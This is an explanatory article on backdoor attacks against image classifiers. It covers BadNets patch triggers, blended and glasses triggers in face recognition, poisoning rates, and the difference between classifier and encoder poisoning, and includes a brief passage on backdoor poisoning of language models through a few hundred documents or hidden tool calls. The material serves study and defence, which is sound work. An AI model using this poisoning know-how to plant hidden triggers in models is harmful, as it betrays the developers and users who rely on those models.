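# Backdoor attacks on classifier training and how they differ from encoder poisoning

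## How classifiers are built and where a backdoor can enter

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a machine-learning model give an answer the attacker chose in advance when its input contains a trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. The trigger can be almost any feature, such as a yellow sticker on a road sign, a slight distortion of a whole photograph, or a name in a film review. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the papers that started this line of research, demonstrated a backdoor in a classifier of American street signs, which mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a small sticker on them.

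Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. People either train a whole network on labelled pictures or put a small classifier on top of an encoder, a large network that somebody else has already trained to turn pictures into lists of numbers. An attacker can insert a backdoor at different points in each case, so the literature distinguishes attacks on the training of a classifier from attacks on the encoder.

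### Training on labelled examples

Supervised training starts from examples to which someone has attached the right answer. Gu and colleagues write the network as a function $F_\Theta$, where $\Theta$ stands for its weights, often millions of numbers. The function takes an image $x$ and returns one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ compares that output with the label $z$ and returns a number that grows with the error. Training looks for the weights with the smallest total loss over all $S$ training images:

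$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\right)$$

In practice, the training program solves this approximately. It takes a small batch of images, computes the loss, and calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. It then shifts every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with the next batch and goes through the whole training set many times.

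The loss formula doesn't account for whether the labels are correct or which part of the image the weights come to depend on. If several hundred images with a white square in the corner are all labeled "truck", weights that connect white squares with trucks lower the loss, and training will tend to find them.

A network can also do well on its training images by memorising them, so developers hold back a validation set and measure accuracy on that. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends data and a network design to a cloud service and gets weights back. The user accepts the weights if accuracy on the held-out images reaches an agreed level $a^*$, and checks nothing else.

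### Building on somebody else's encoder

Training from scratch is expensive, and labels add to the cost. Transfer learning avoids much of this expense by reusing a network trained for a different task. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) divides such a network into a feature extractor, whose layers pick out generally useful shapes and textures, and task-specific layers, which turn those features into a class. The user replaces the task-specific layers and trains the new ones. The extractor is either frozen or fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the new task.

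Self-supervised learning goes further and needs no class labels to train the extractor. The encoder's developers train it on many unlabelled images, for instance by rewarding similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar outputs for different pictures. The trained encoder turns any image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the image. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) trained ordinary downstream classifiers on such vectors, using small networks with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons. For STL10, a benchmark with ten classes of objects and animals, 5,000 labelled images were enough to train one.

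Some downstream classifiers need no training. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose feature vectors are directly comparable. To build a zero-shot classifier for traffic signs, the user writes a sentence for each class ("A photo of a stop sign", "A photo of a yield sign"), encodes the sentences with the text encoder, and assigns each new image to the class whose sentence vector is closest in direction to the image's vector. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, therefore describes the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. Zero-shot accuracy varies widely. In tests by Jia and colleagues, CLIP correctly classified 94.60% of the images in STL10 but only 29.83% of those in a German benchmark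 with 43 kinds of traffic sign.

Training an encoder of this kind is so expensive that most users turn to third-party encoders of uncertain provenance, according to *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in vision encoders.

### What a backdoor is, and how to measure one

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, give a compact definition. Let $F$ be the honest model and $G$ the backdoored one. Then

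$$G(x)=\begin{cases}F(x) & \text{if } x \text{ carries no trigger}\\ R & \text{if } x \text{ carries the trigger}\end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the attacker's chosen output. In a classifier that output is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. For a patch or sticker, Li and colleagues write the stamping of the trigger as $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$. The mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels to overwrite and 0 elsewhere, $p$ holds the new pixel values, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The definition is an ideal, and real backdoored models only come close to it. Some attackers also want less than it demands, for instance a trigger that works on stop signs and on no other sign.

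Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which should match that of a model with no backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

Jia and colleagues' results on STL10 show why a clean validation set doesn't reveal a backdoor. The STL10 test set has 8,000 images in ten classes. A classifier built on a clean encoder labelled 76.14% of them correctly, and one built on the backdoored encoder labelled 76.18% correctly, a difference of about three images. When the researchers added a white square to the test images, the backdoored classifier labelled 99.73% of them as trucks. No amount of extra clean test data would have exposed this, because the two models agree on clean images. A tester would have to include the trigger by luck. That may be conceivable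 for a white square, but *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) presents an image trigger with 300 bits of entropy. Someone who already knew the general style of trigger would still need 300 correct yes-or-no guesses in a row to find it.

The success rate should also be compared with how often a clean classifier gives the target label on the same triggered images. The clean STL10 classifier labeled 10.38% of images with the white square "truck", about what an even spread over ten classes would give, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 99.73% success rate. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the clean classifier already gave the target label, the digit one, to 37.53% of triggered images, because one is the most common digit in the set. A 40% success rate on SVHN would therefore show almost no effect from the backdoor.

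In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) object that the usual success rate also counts images that already belonged to the target class. Their stricter flip rate considers only images from other classes, and counts those that the model puts in the target class with the trigger but not without it. On tissue images with two classes, tumour and no tumour, one older attack had a success rate of 57.02% but a flip rate of 1.89%, so a failed attack looked half-successful by the usual measure. The distortion is much smaller with ten or more balanced classes, and most of the classic results come from such data.

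### Adversarial examples and plain sabotage

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Adversarial examples work against models nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues compare them to bugs in non-malicious software, whereas a backdoor is a flaw that the attacker inserted deliberately.

The distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples is less clear for universal adversarial patches, single patterns that push many different images towards a wrong class. Gao and colleagues call the universal patch a "ghost" backdoor, an unintended property of a clean model with much the same effect. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) conclude from this similarity that the backdoor attacker is worse off, because they must alter both the model and the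 input to get a result that the patch attacker gets by altering only the input.

The main reason to plant a backdoor instead of using a universal patch is that the attacker can choose the trigger. A universal patch exploits weaknesses the model already has, so the attacker cannot freely choose its shape, and it tends to be large and less reliable at producing one particular wrong answer. A backdoor trigger can be a single pixel or an ordinary pair of glasses. It can also be something that appears without the attacker's help, such as a name in a review, in which case no one has to alter the input. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, states in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test data. This is true of the sticker on the stop sign but not of triggers that appear without the attacker's help, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had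 demonstrated five years earlier.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether solving the problem of adversarial examples would solve backdoors. Gu and colleagues expected that it would not, because neural networks are designed to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concede that a model with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input never alter its answer would also resist small pixel triggers. That guarantee does not cover triggers that are physical objects or naturally occurring words, so Gu and colleagues seem right on the broader question.

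NIST classifies poisoning that only lowers accuracy as an attack on availability, because it stops a system from being useful. Backdoors are attacks on integrity, because the system keeps working but gives wrong answers when the attacker wants them. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data could make the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They thought such an attack would probably be detected in practice, because a validation set would immediately show the damage.

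### Following one classifier from data to use

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Suppose a company wants a traffic-sign classifier for its cars.

The company begins by collecting labelled photographs, some from volunteers and some from the web. Anyone who contributes a few of those pictures controls part of the sum that training minimises. The company also needs training code, much of which comes from open-source projects with many contributors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three of the most popular code collections for PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework, and found that the tests of the loss computation checked the shape of the result but not its value. Clifford and colleagues cite a real case of tampering, in which someone slipped a malicious package in among PyTorch's dependencies at a time when users were downloading the framework over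 15 million times a month. If the company has a cloud service train the classifier or downloads a finished one, it receives weights that the supplier may have retrained or set by hand.

A company that instead builds on a pre-trained encoder faces two further risks. The encoder's makers may have collected poisoned images among the hundreds of millions they used to train it. The encoder itself may also have been tampered with, either by a dishonest supplier or by a third party who altered the weights of a clean encoder and republished it. Jia and colleagues consider both kinds of attacker. In each case, the company can train its own small classifier on clean data and the classifier can still have a backdoor.

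| Entry point | What the attacker changes | What can still be entirely honest |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled training data | Some images, and often their labels | The code and the training run |
| Training code | Usually the loss computation | The data and the person running the code |
| Finished classifier weights | The weights, by retraining or direct editing | The user's validation test |
| Pre-training data | Some of the unlabelled images or image–text pairs | The encoder's training, and everything downstream |
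| Encoder weights | The weights of the feature extractor | Everything downstream |

Clifford and colleagues also map attacks through the order in which training examples arrive, through the network's architecture, and through the compiler that turns a finished model into machine code, which is where their own attack takes place. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) credits the security company Protect AI with the first confirmed compiler-level insertions outside the laboratory. An attacker on the same machine can also flip bits of the weights in memory while the model runs. Surveys classify these attacks differently. Gao and colleagues count six attack surfaces, while Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, use three stages of injection, namely the dataset, the model's parameters and the moment of use.

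### Two families, and some attacks between them

Jia and colleagues observed that earlier attacks compromise the training of the classifier itself, by poisoning its labelled data, fine-tuning it maliciously or tampering with the training algorithm. These conventional backdoor attacks fail if the user trains the classifier cleanly, and they don't apply to a zero-shot classifier, which has no training to corrupt. Encoder poisoning happens one stage earlier and compromises the encoder without interfering with the user's work. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a more recent paper on protecting encoders, divides encoder poisoning into attacks that poison the pre-training data and attacks that modify the encoder's weights directly.

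A fair number of attacks combine features of classifier backdoors and encoder poisoning. The BadNets paper already included one, a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs whose backdoor still did damage after the classifier was retrained on Swedish signs. The Latent Backdoor Attack of Yao and colleagues uses plenty of labelled data, as a conventional attack would, to plant a backdoor in a "teacher" classifier, but the backdoor is meant to affect a "student" classifier that someone else later derives from the teacher.

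Jin and colleagues also study an attack that falls between encoder poisoning and classifier backdoors. Their attacker releases a poisoned encoder, but needs a small labelled dataset resembling the victim's task to poison it, and the backdoor becomes active only after the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. They also report that the success rate of the Latent Backdoor Attack falls from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tunes every layer instead of leaving part of the encoder frozen.

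## BadNets: mislabelled images with a trigger

The attack in *BadNets* is about the simplest way to put a backdoor into a classifier. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, put a patch trigger (a small block of pixels that covers part of the picture) on each copy, gave the copies false labels, and trained the network. Researchers call this dirty-label poisoning because anyone who looks at a poisoned image can see that its label is wrong.

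### Who the attacker is

Gu and colleagues considered two attackers. One runs the cloud training service described earlier. This attacker can add training images, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand, but never sees the customer's validation images and can't change the network design. If the attacker could change the design, the attack would be trivial, because a second network could look for the trigger and override the first. In 2017 it was an open question whether a standard network could both classify images and respond to the trigger with the neurons it already had.

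Gu and colleagues define backdoors more broadly than the earlier definition, which has one fixed output for all triggered images. Their attacker gives each triggered image a wrong label, which can be the same target class every time or depend on the image. They also include untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer will do.

The other attacker publishes a finished network online, and a user downloads it and retrains part of it for a different task. This attacker has less control, since they may not know which classes the user will want. To find out how hard it would be to slip such a network into circulation, Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks, with 39 models. They found 22 download pages without a checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file is the original. One model had a checksum that didn't match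 its file. It had 24 user comments, and none of them mentioned the mismatch. (Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had simply forgotten to update the code.)

All of Gu and colleagues' experiments start from poisoned data, so in principle someone who only contributes images could mount the same attack. But in some runs on handwritten digits, they had to adjust the step size and batch size before training converged, which a contributor couldn't have done.

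### Why the network learns the trigger

The attacker picks a share $\rho$ of the $S$ training images at random, copies them, stamps the trigger on the copies, and adds them to the training set with new labels. Write $A(x)$ for the stamped version of $x$, $t(z)$ for the false label given to an image whose true label is $z$, and $P$ for the set of copied images. Training on the poisoned set then minimises

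$$\sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\right) \;+\; \sum_{j \in P} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(A(x_j)),\, t(z_j)\right)$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss, and the attacker adds the second. Because the copies are extra images, they make up $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the final set, or 9.1% when $\rho$ is 10%. Many later studies stamp the trigger on the original images instead of adding copies, so poisoning rates from different papers aren't exactly comparable.

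The second sum can dominate the loss even when it covers a small share of the images. Suppose there are 1,000 clean photographs in ten equal classes, and the attacker adds 100 stamped copies of pictures that don't show trucks, all labelled "truck". The loss for an image is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. Take a well-trained network that gives 99.1% to the correct class and 0.1% to each of the other nine. The loss for a clean image is $-\ln 0.991 \approx 0.009$, so the total for all 1,000 is about 9. If the network ignores the patch, the loss for each stamped copy is $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$, so the 100 copies, one eleventh of the data, add about 691, which is almost 99% of the total loss.

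Training can't reduce the loss much unless the network uses the patch. Each stamped copy has an unstamped original with the true label, and a network that ignores the patch has to give both the same prediction. Even if it memorised which 100 pictures the attacker had copied, it could do no better than give 50% to each of the two labels, for a total loss of $200 \times \ln 2 \approx 139$ on the 200 originals and copies. A network that uses the patch can give every image's training label a probability of 99.1%, and the loss on the whole poisoned set is then about 10.

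The backdoor requires only a tiny change to the network. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the weight that connects it to the score for "truck". On a stamped image, $w$ multiplies the odds of "truck" by $e^w$. At $w = 6.9$, "truck" is as likely as the true class, and at $w = 11.6$ its probability is 99.1%. On a clean image the neuron outputs 0, so $w$ has no effect. At the start of training, each stamped copy pushes $w$ upwards with a gradient of magnitude 0.999 (one minus the probability of "truck"), while clean images contribute no gradient to $w$. The same weight applies to stamped cats, ships and birds, so the backdoor also works on images that the network has never seen. For these reasons, researchers describe the trigger as a shortcut.

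The example assumes that a patch-detecting neuron already exists, whereas a deep network has to build one. A linear classifier on raw pixels doesn't need to, because every pixel has its own weight for every class. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a 3×3-pixel white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images and relabelled them. They trained two kinds of linear model and a random forest, a method based on decision trees, on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The attack success rate was between 96.67% and 100% in every combination, so the vulnerability isn't limited to deep learning. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on the digits and fell by at most 3.3 points on clothing.

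*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests 12 attacks against 16 defences, measures the same mechanism in a deep network. During training, poisoned images produced larger gradients than clean images did. Their gradients were also more similar to one another, since the poisoned images all push the network towards the same class. These measurements used a faint, blended trigger. With BadNets, networks fitted the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones, the reverse of the usual order, even though the final backdoor was strong. The suggested explanation is that augmentation, the routine practice of randomly altering training images, can disturb a small patch. The shortcut account seems right about what the network ends up learning, but the network doesn't always learn the shortcut first.

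### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a small network with two convolutional layers that reached 99.5% accuracy. They tried two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. The dark corner also made the attack easier, because no clean image trained the network to ignore bright pixels there.

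In the single-target attack, the attacker wants the network to label a triggered image of digit $i$ as digit $j$. Gu and colleagues ran it for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits with the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time, and this rate was highest for the attack that turned ones into fives.

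The all-to-all attack is harder because every triggered digit $i$ should be classified as $i+1$. The network has to recognise the digit as well as the trigger, so a single weight from a patch detector to one class isn't enough. The standard network still learned the attack. Its average error was 0.56% on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, and 0.48% on clean images, compared with 0.50% for the honest network. Nines had the highest error, 0.99% both with and without the trigger, which is consistent with the network still recognising the digit before it shifts the answer.

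Gu and colleagues displayed the filters in the first layer of the all-to-all networks. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to detect one local feature. For both triggers, some filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger, which suggests that the networks had learned to detect it without any change to their design.

BadNets also varied the share of triggered images in the training set. As the share grew, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose. The attack still worked at a share of 10%, which is high by current standards.

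Later work suggests that a backdoor meant for images from one class can also affect images from other classes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested BadNets backdoors in classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten classes and 50,000 training images, where only images from one source class were stamped with the trigger. The trigger then sent 92.16% of images from that class to the target class, but also 54.27% of images from classes that the attacker had not meant to affect. On German traffic signs with seven source classes, the rate for unintended classes reached 98.84%. These networks had mostly learned to assign any image with the patch to the target class.

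An attacker can reduce this collateral damage by also stamping some images from the other classes and leaving their labels correct. In the worked example, these images counteract $w$ when the patch appears on a picture from one of those classes. In the same study, collateral damage fell from 98.84% to 6.54% on the traffic signs and from 54.27% to 24.55% on CIFAR-10.

### Stop signs

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues attacked a detector that sorted American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The detector used Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of a photograph that may contain an object and then classifies each region. The data set had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The researchers scaled each trigger to the size of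 the sign but couldn't adjust it to the sign's angle, which the data didn't include.

In the single-target version, a stop sign with a sticker should come out as a speed limit.

| Network | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | not reported | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
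| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues' claim that the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by less than 1% holds for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered it by 2.9 percentage points overall and by 12 points on speed-limit signs. A customer who checked only average accuracy might have accepted all three networks, but would have had reason to be suspicious after checking each class separately.

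The table doesn't show how often an honestly trained network misreads a stickered stop sign as a speed limit. In another BadNets test, such a network still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so it can have misread at most 18.7% of them as speed limits. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the backdoored network's 90.3% misreading rate.

The other test was a random-target attack, which aims to make the network mislabel any triggered sign. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of the triggered signs correctly. The honestly trained network classified 82.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.0% without the stickers, so the stickers reduce accuracy somewhat just by covering part of the sign.

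The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger pasted into training images digitally can work as a physical object, but one photograph isn't enough to establish how reliably it works at different distances or in different light.

BadNets found no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in the sign detectors. The paper suggests this is partly because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its trigger detector over several layers. The last convolutional layer, however, had three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

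More recent results on object detectors are less favourable to an attacker who controls only the data. *BadDet+* (2026) includes tests on traffic signs with triggers at random positions. Poisoning meant to change an object's class worked on only two detector designs, DINO and YOLOv5, and only at poisoning rates above 50%. Poisoning meant to make the detector miss objects didn't work without changes to the training procedure. Gu and colleagues had an easier task, with three classes and a sticker at the bottom of every sign, so their success rates are a poor guide to detectors in general.

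### From American to Swedish signs

In the last experiment, the attacker trains a backdoored network on American signs and publishes it. A user downloads it and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and trains the three remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. Gu and colleagues compared the result with a Swedish network built in the same way from an American network with no backdoor.

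The backdoored Swedish network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs, slightly more than the one without a backdoor, and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. To strengthen the backdoor's effect, the researchers multiplied the American network's weights leading into the three groups of trigger neurons by a factor $k$, then repeated the Swedish retraining for each value of $k$.

| Swedish network | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Difference (points) |
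|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| Backdoored, $k=1$ (unamplified) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| Backdoored, $k=10$ | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| Backdoored, $k=20$ | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| Backdoored, $k=50$ | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| Backdoored, $k=100$ | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

The abstract of *BadNets* gives the average loss of accuracy in this experiment as 25%. In the body of the paper, Gu and colleagues attribute this figure to the network with the backdoor amplified at $k=20$, whose accuracy on stickered signs is $70.2 - 45.1 = 25.1$ points below the honest network's. The sticker lowers the accuracy of the unamplified backdoored network by $74.9 - 61.6 = 13.3$ points. It also lowers the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points, so the backdoor accounts for 10.8. Gu and colleagues report a 3% loss of accuracy on clean images at $k=20$, but in their table, clean accuracy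 is 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below the unamplified backdoored network's.

The losses also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Without amplification, the trigger lowered accuracy on warning signs by 22.6 points in the backdoored network and 17.3 points in the honestly trained network, so most of the backdoored network's loss came from the sticker itself and not from the backdoor. On mandatory signs, the losses were 22.3 and 4.8 points, so most of the loss came from the backdoor.

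In all these runs the attacker only lowers accuracy and doesn't choose which wrong label a Swedish sign receives, whereas they could choose the label for the American stop sign. A likely reason is that the trigger neurons send an arbitrary signal into the final layers, which amplification only strengthens. These neurons sit in layers that the user didn't retrain, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that they still fire when the sticker appears. But the user retrained the later layers on clean signs, which don't activate these neurons, so the weights leading out of them probably stayed close to their random starting values. Latent backdoors, which came later, were an attempt to get a chosen label out of the retrained network.

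### How much poison an attacker needs

Backdoor attacks can work with far less than the 10% poisoning used in the digit experiment. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports a search for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked, with one target class for all triggered images. On CIFAR-10, adding a three-by-three-pixel patch to 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images, gave a success rate of 99.92%. Clean accuracy was 91.59%, against 91.61% for clean networks. On the German traffic signs, poisoning 0.1%, or about 39 images, gave a success rate of 97.90%. A 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, required 1%, or about 200 images, for a success rate of 95.69%. The clean and poisoned networks had the same training settings, which resolves the doubt left by the digit experiments. An attacker can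 plant this kind of backdoor by contributing a few dozen images, without any control over the training.

Smaller triggers need more poisoned images. In the same experiments, a faint change to a single pixel needed 0.5% poisoning on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on the traffic signs to reach a success rate slightly above 90%. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, reports the same trade-off, since every attack tested there had trouble when both the trigger and the number of poisoned images were small. It also reports that 0.3% poisoning can give a success rate above 95% when the training classes are extremely unequal in size.

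In theory a single poisoned example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this under certain conditions for linear models and for simple deep networks. Their attacker doesn't know the training data, but does know its size, the largest possible length $R$ of a clean input (treated as a list of numbers), and the training method. For one type of linear classifier, the poisoned example must have a length $r$ of at least

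$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of clean examples, $C$ is a constant that sets how closely the classifier fits its training data, and $\tau$ limits how much any clean example may point in the same direction as the poisoned one. If the clean data have no component in that direction, $\tau$ is 0 and the bound shrinks to $1/\sqrt{C}$, however large the training set is. The dark corner of the MNIST images is such a direction. If $\tau$ is above 0, the required length grows with $n$, and since pixels have a maximum brightness, an example that long may not be a possible image. In experiments on real data, Peinemann and colleagues needed much shorter examples than the worst case. They didn't study whether a filter for unusual training data would catch these examples, and their results don't show that one photograph with a sticker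 would be enough for BadNets.

It is less clear whether a larger clean data set protects against a fixed number of poisoned images. Work on language models suggests that it may not. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text, and 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, when fine-tuning a language model to make hidden calls to software tools. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. So there is no universal number, and neither result is about images.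 The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign figures, about 50 and 39 images, are consistent with a constant count, but those two training sets are too similar in size to test it.

### BadNets as a baseline

Researchers still use BadNets to test new defences. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses it as one of three standard attacks, with 200 backdoored networks per attack on CIFAR-10. To isolate the effect of the poison, it pairs each one with a clean network that has the same design, settings and random seed. But the poisoning rates run from 5% to 50%, at least fifty times the rate needed for the same patch to work on the same data.

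Testing at high poisoning rates can make a defence look better than it is. Published detectors do markedly worse against BadNets at 0.1% than at 5%. The BackdoorBench results suggest that this is because more poison makes poisoned and clean images differ more inside the network, which makes the poisoned ones easier to detect. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes BadNets as weak at a 1% poisoning rate, meaning that the backdoor is harder to tell apart from ordinary features that are also easy to learn. A backdoor that is weak in this sense can still have a success rate near 100%.

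At the usual poisoning rate of 5%, most of the defences in *BackdoorBench* removed BadNets easily, while a blended trigger survived many of them. A defence that fails against BadNets probably isn't much use, but success against it, especially at high poisoning rates, is weak evidence that the defence would stop other attacks. The backdoor can depend on where the patch appears. On CIFAR-10, a network that had learned a trigger in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right corner, but not at the bottom. BadNets leaves a visible patch and a wrong label on every poisoned image, so a person looking through the training set could find them without any special method.

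## Blended triggers and correctly labelled poison

An attacker who can only contribute training images has to get them past whoever checks the data. BadNets images are poorly suited to this because they have a visible patch and a wrong label. Researchers first made the triggers faint, then looked for attacks that work with correct labels.

### Blending a pattern into a face

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) consider a company that uses face recognition instead of badges. An insider adds a few dozen photographs to the training set under the name of a colleague who has access to most rooms, and later enters as that colleague. The insider knows nothing about the network's design or weights and has seen none of the other training images, so is in a much weaker position than the cloud service in BadNets.

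To make the trigger hard to notice, Chen and colleagues mix a pattern into the whole photograph:

$$x' = a\,t + (1-a)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $t$ is the trigger pattern, and $a$ is the blend ratio, between 0 and 1. The formula applies to each pixel separately. If a pixel has a red value of 200 out of 255 and the pattern has a value of 50 in the same place, a blend ratio of 0.2 gives $0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 200 = 170$. A ratio of 0.02 gives 197, almost the original colour. The researchers used a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as patterns. At a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon looks like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to see.

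The attacker can use a different blend ratio for the poisoned images than for the attack itself. Only the training images have to get past an inspector, so the pattern can be faint in them and much stronger in the image the attacker later shows to the system.

The experiments used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people from YouTube videos, and a face recognition network trained from scratch. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%. The success rates below are for attacks that blended the noise pattern into the poisoned images at a ratio of 0.2.

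| Poisoned images | Ratio 0.1 at test time | Ratio 0.2 at test time | Ratio 0.5 at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 230 | 5.06% | 74.70% | 99.92% |
| 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
| 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

Strengthening the pattern at test time helped the attack more than poisoning ten times as many images did. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the 97.83% achieved by a network trained without poisoned data.

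The 115 poisoned images are about 0.02% of a data set of 600,000. But the average person in the data set has fewer than 470 pictures, so the poison would make up about a fifth of the images labelled as the target. For attacks on a single class, the poisoned share of that class can matter more than the poisoned share of the whole training set.

A pattern that covers the whole image is awkward to produce in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses as a trigger. When they pasted medium-sized purple sunglasses onto faces, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%. 57 images were also enough when they blended the sunglasses in at a ratio of 0.2 for training and showed them at full strength in the attack. Black-framed reading glasses were much less effective. With 57 blended images, the large version had a success rate of 7.25%, although 577 images were enough for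 every pair tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. Other glasses didn't activate the backdoor.

They also tried real glasses, photographing five friends wearing them from five angles. For each person, the poisoned set contained photographs of the other four and some digitally edited faces. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images gave a 100% success rate for two of the five people, but even 200 didn't for the other three. With reading glasses, 80 images were enough for the attack to work from at least one angle for each person. This is better evidence for physical triggers than the single photograph of a Post-it note in BadNets, though five people is still a small sample.

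The smallest attack in the paper needed only five poisoned images, all noisy copies of one photograph of the attacker. It succeeded in all ten experiments, but the test images were also noisy copies of that photograph. The network therefore only had to memorise one picture, whereas the sunglasses trigger had to work on faces the network had never seen.

### Why correct labels get in the way

All of this is still dirty-label poisoning, because each picture shows one person and its label names another. An inspector might miss the mismatch among 1,283 strangers, but most wrong labels are easier to spot. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech".

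Inspectors don't have to look at every image to find poisoned ones. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to calculate the loss on a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. Wrong labels tend to produce a high loss, and about 20 of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned. A random selection of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Even one obviously mislabelled image with a strange pattern in the corner could reveal the attack.

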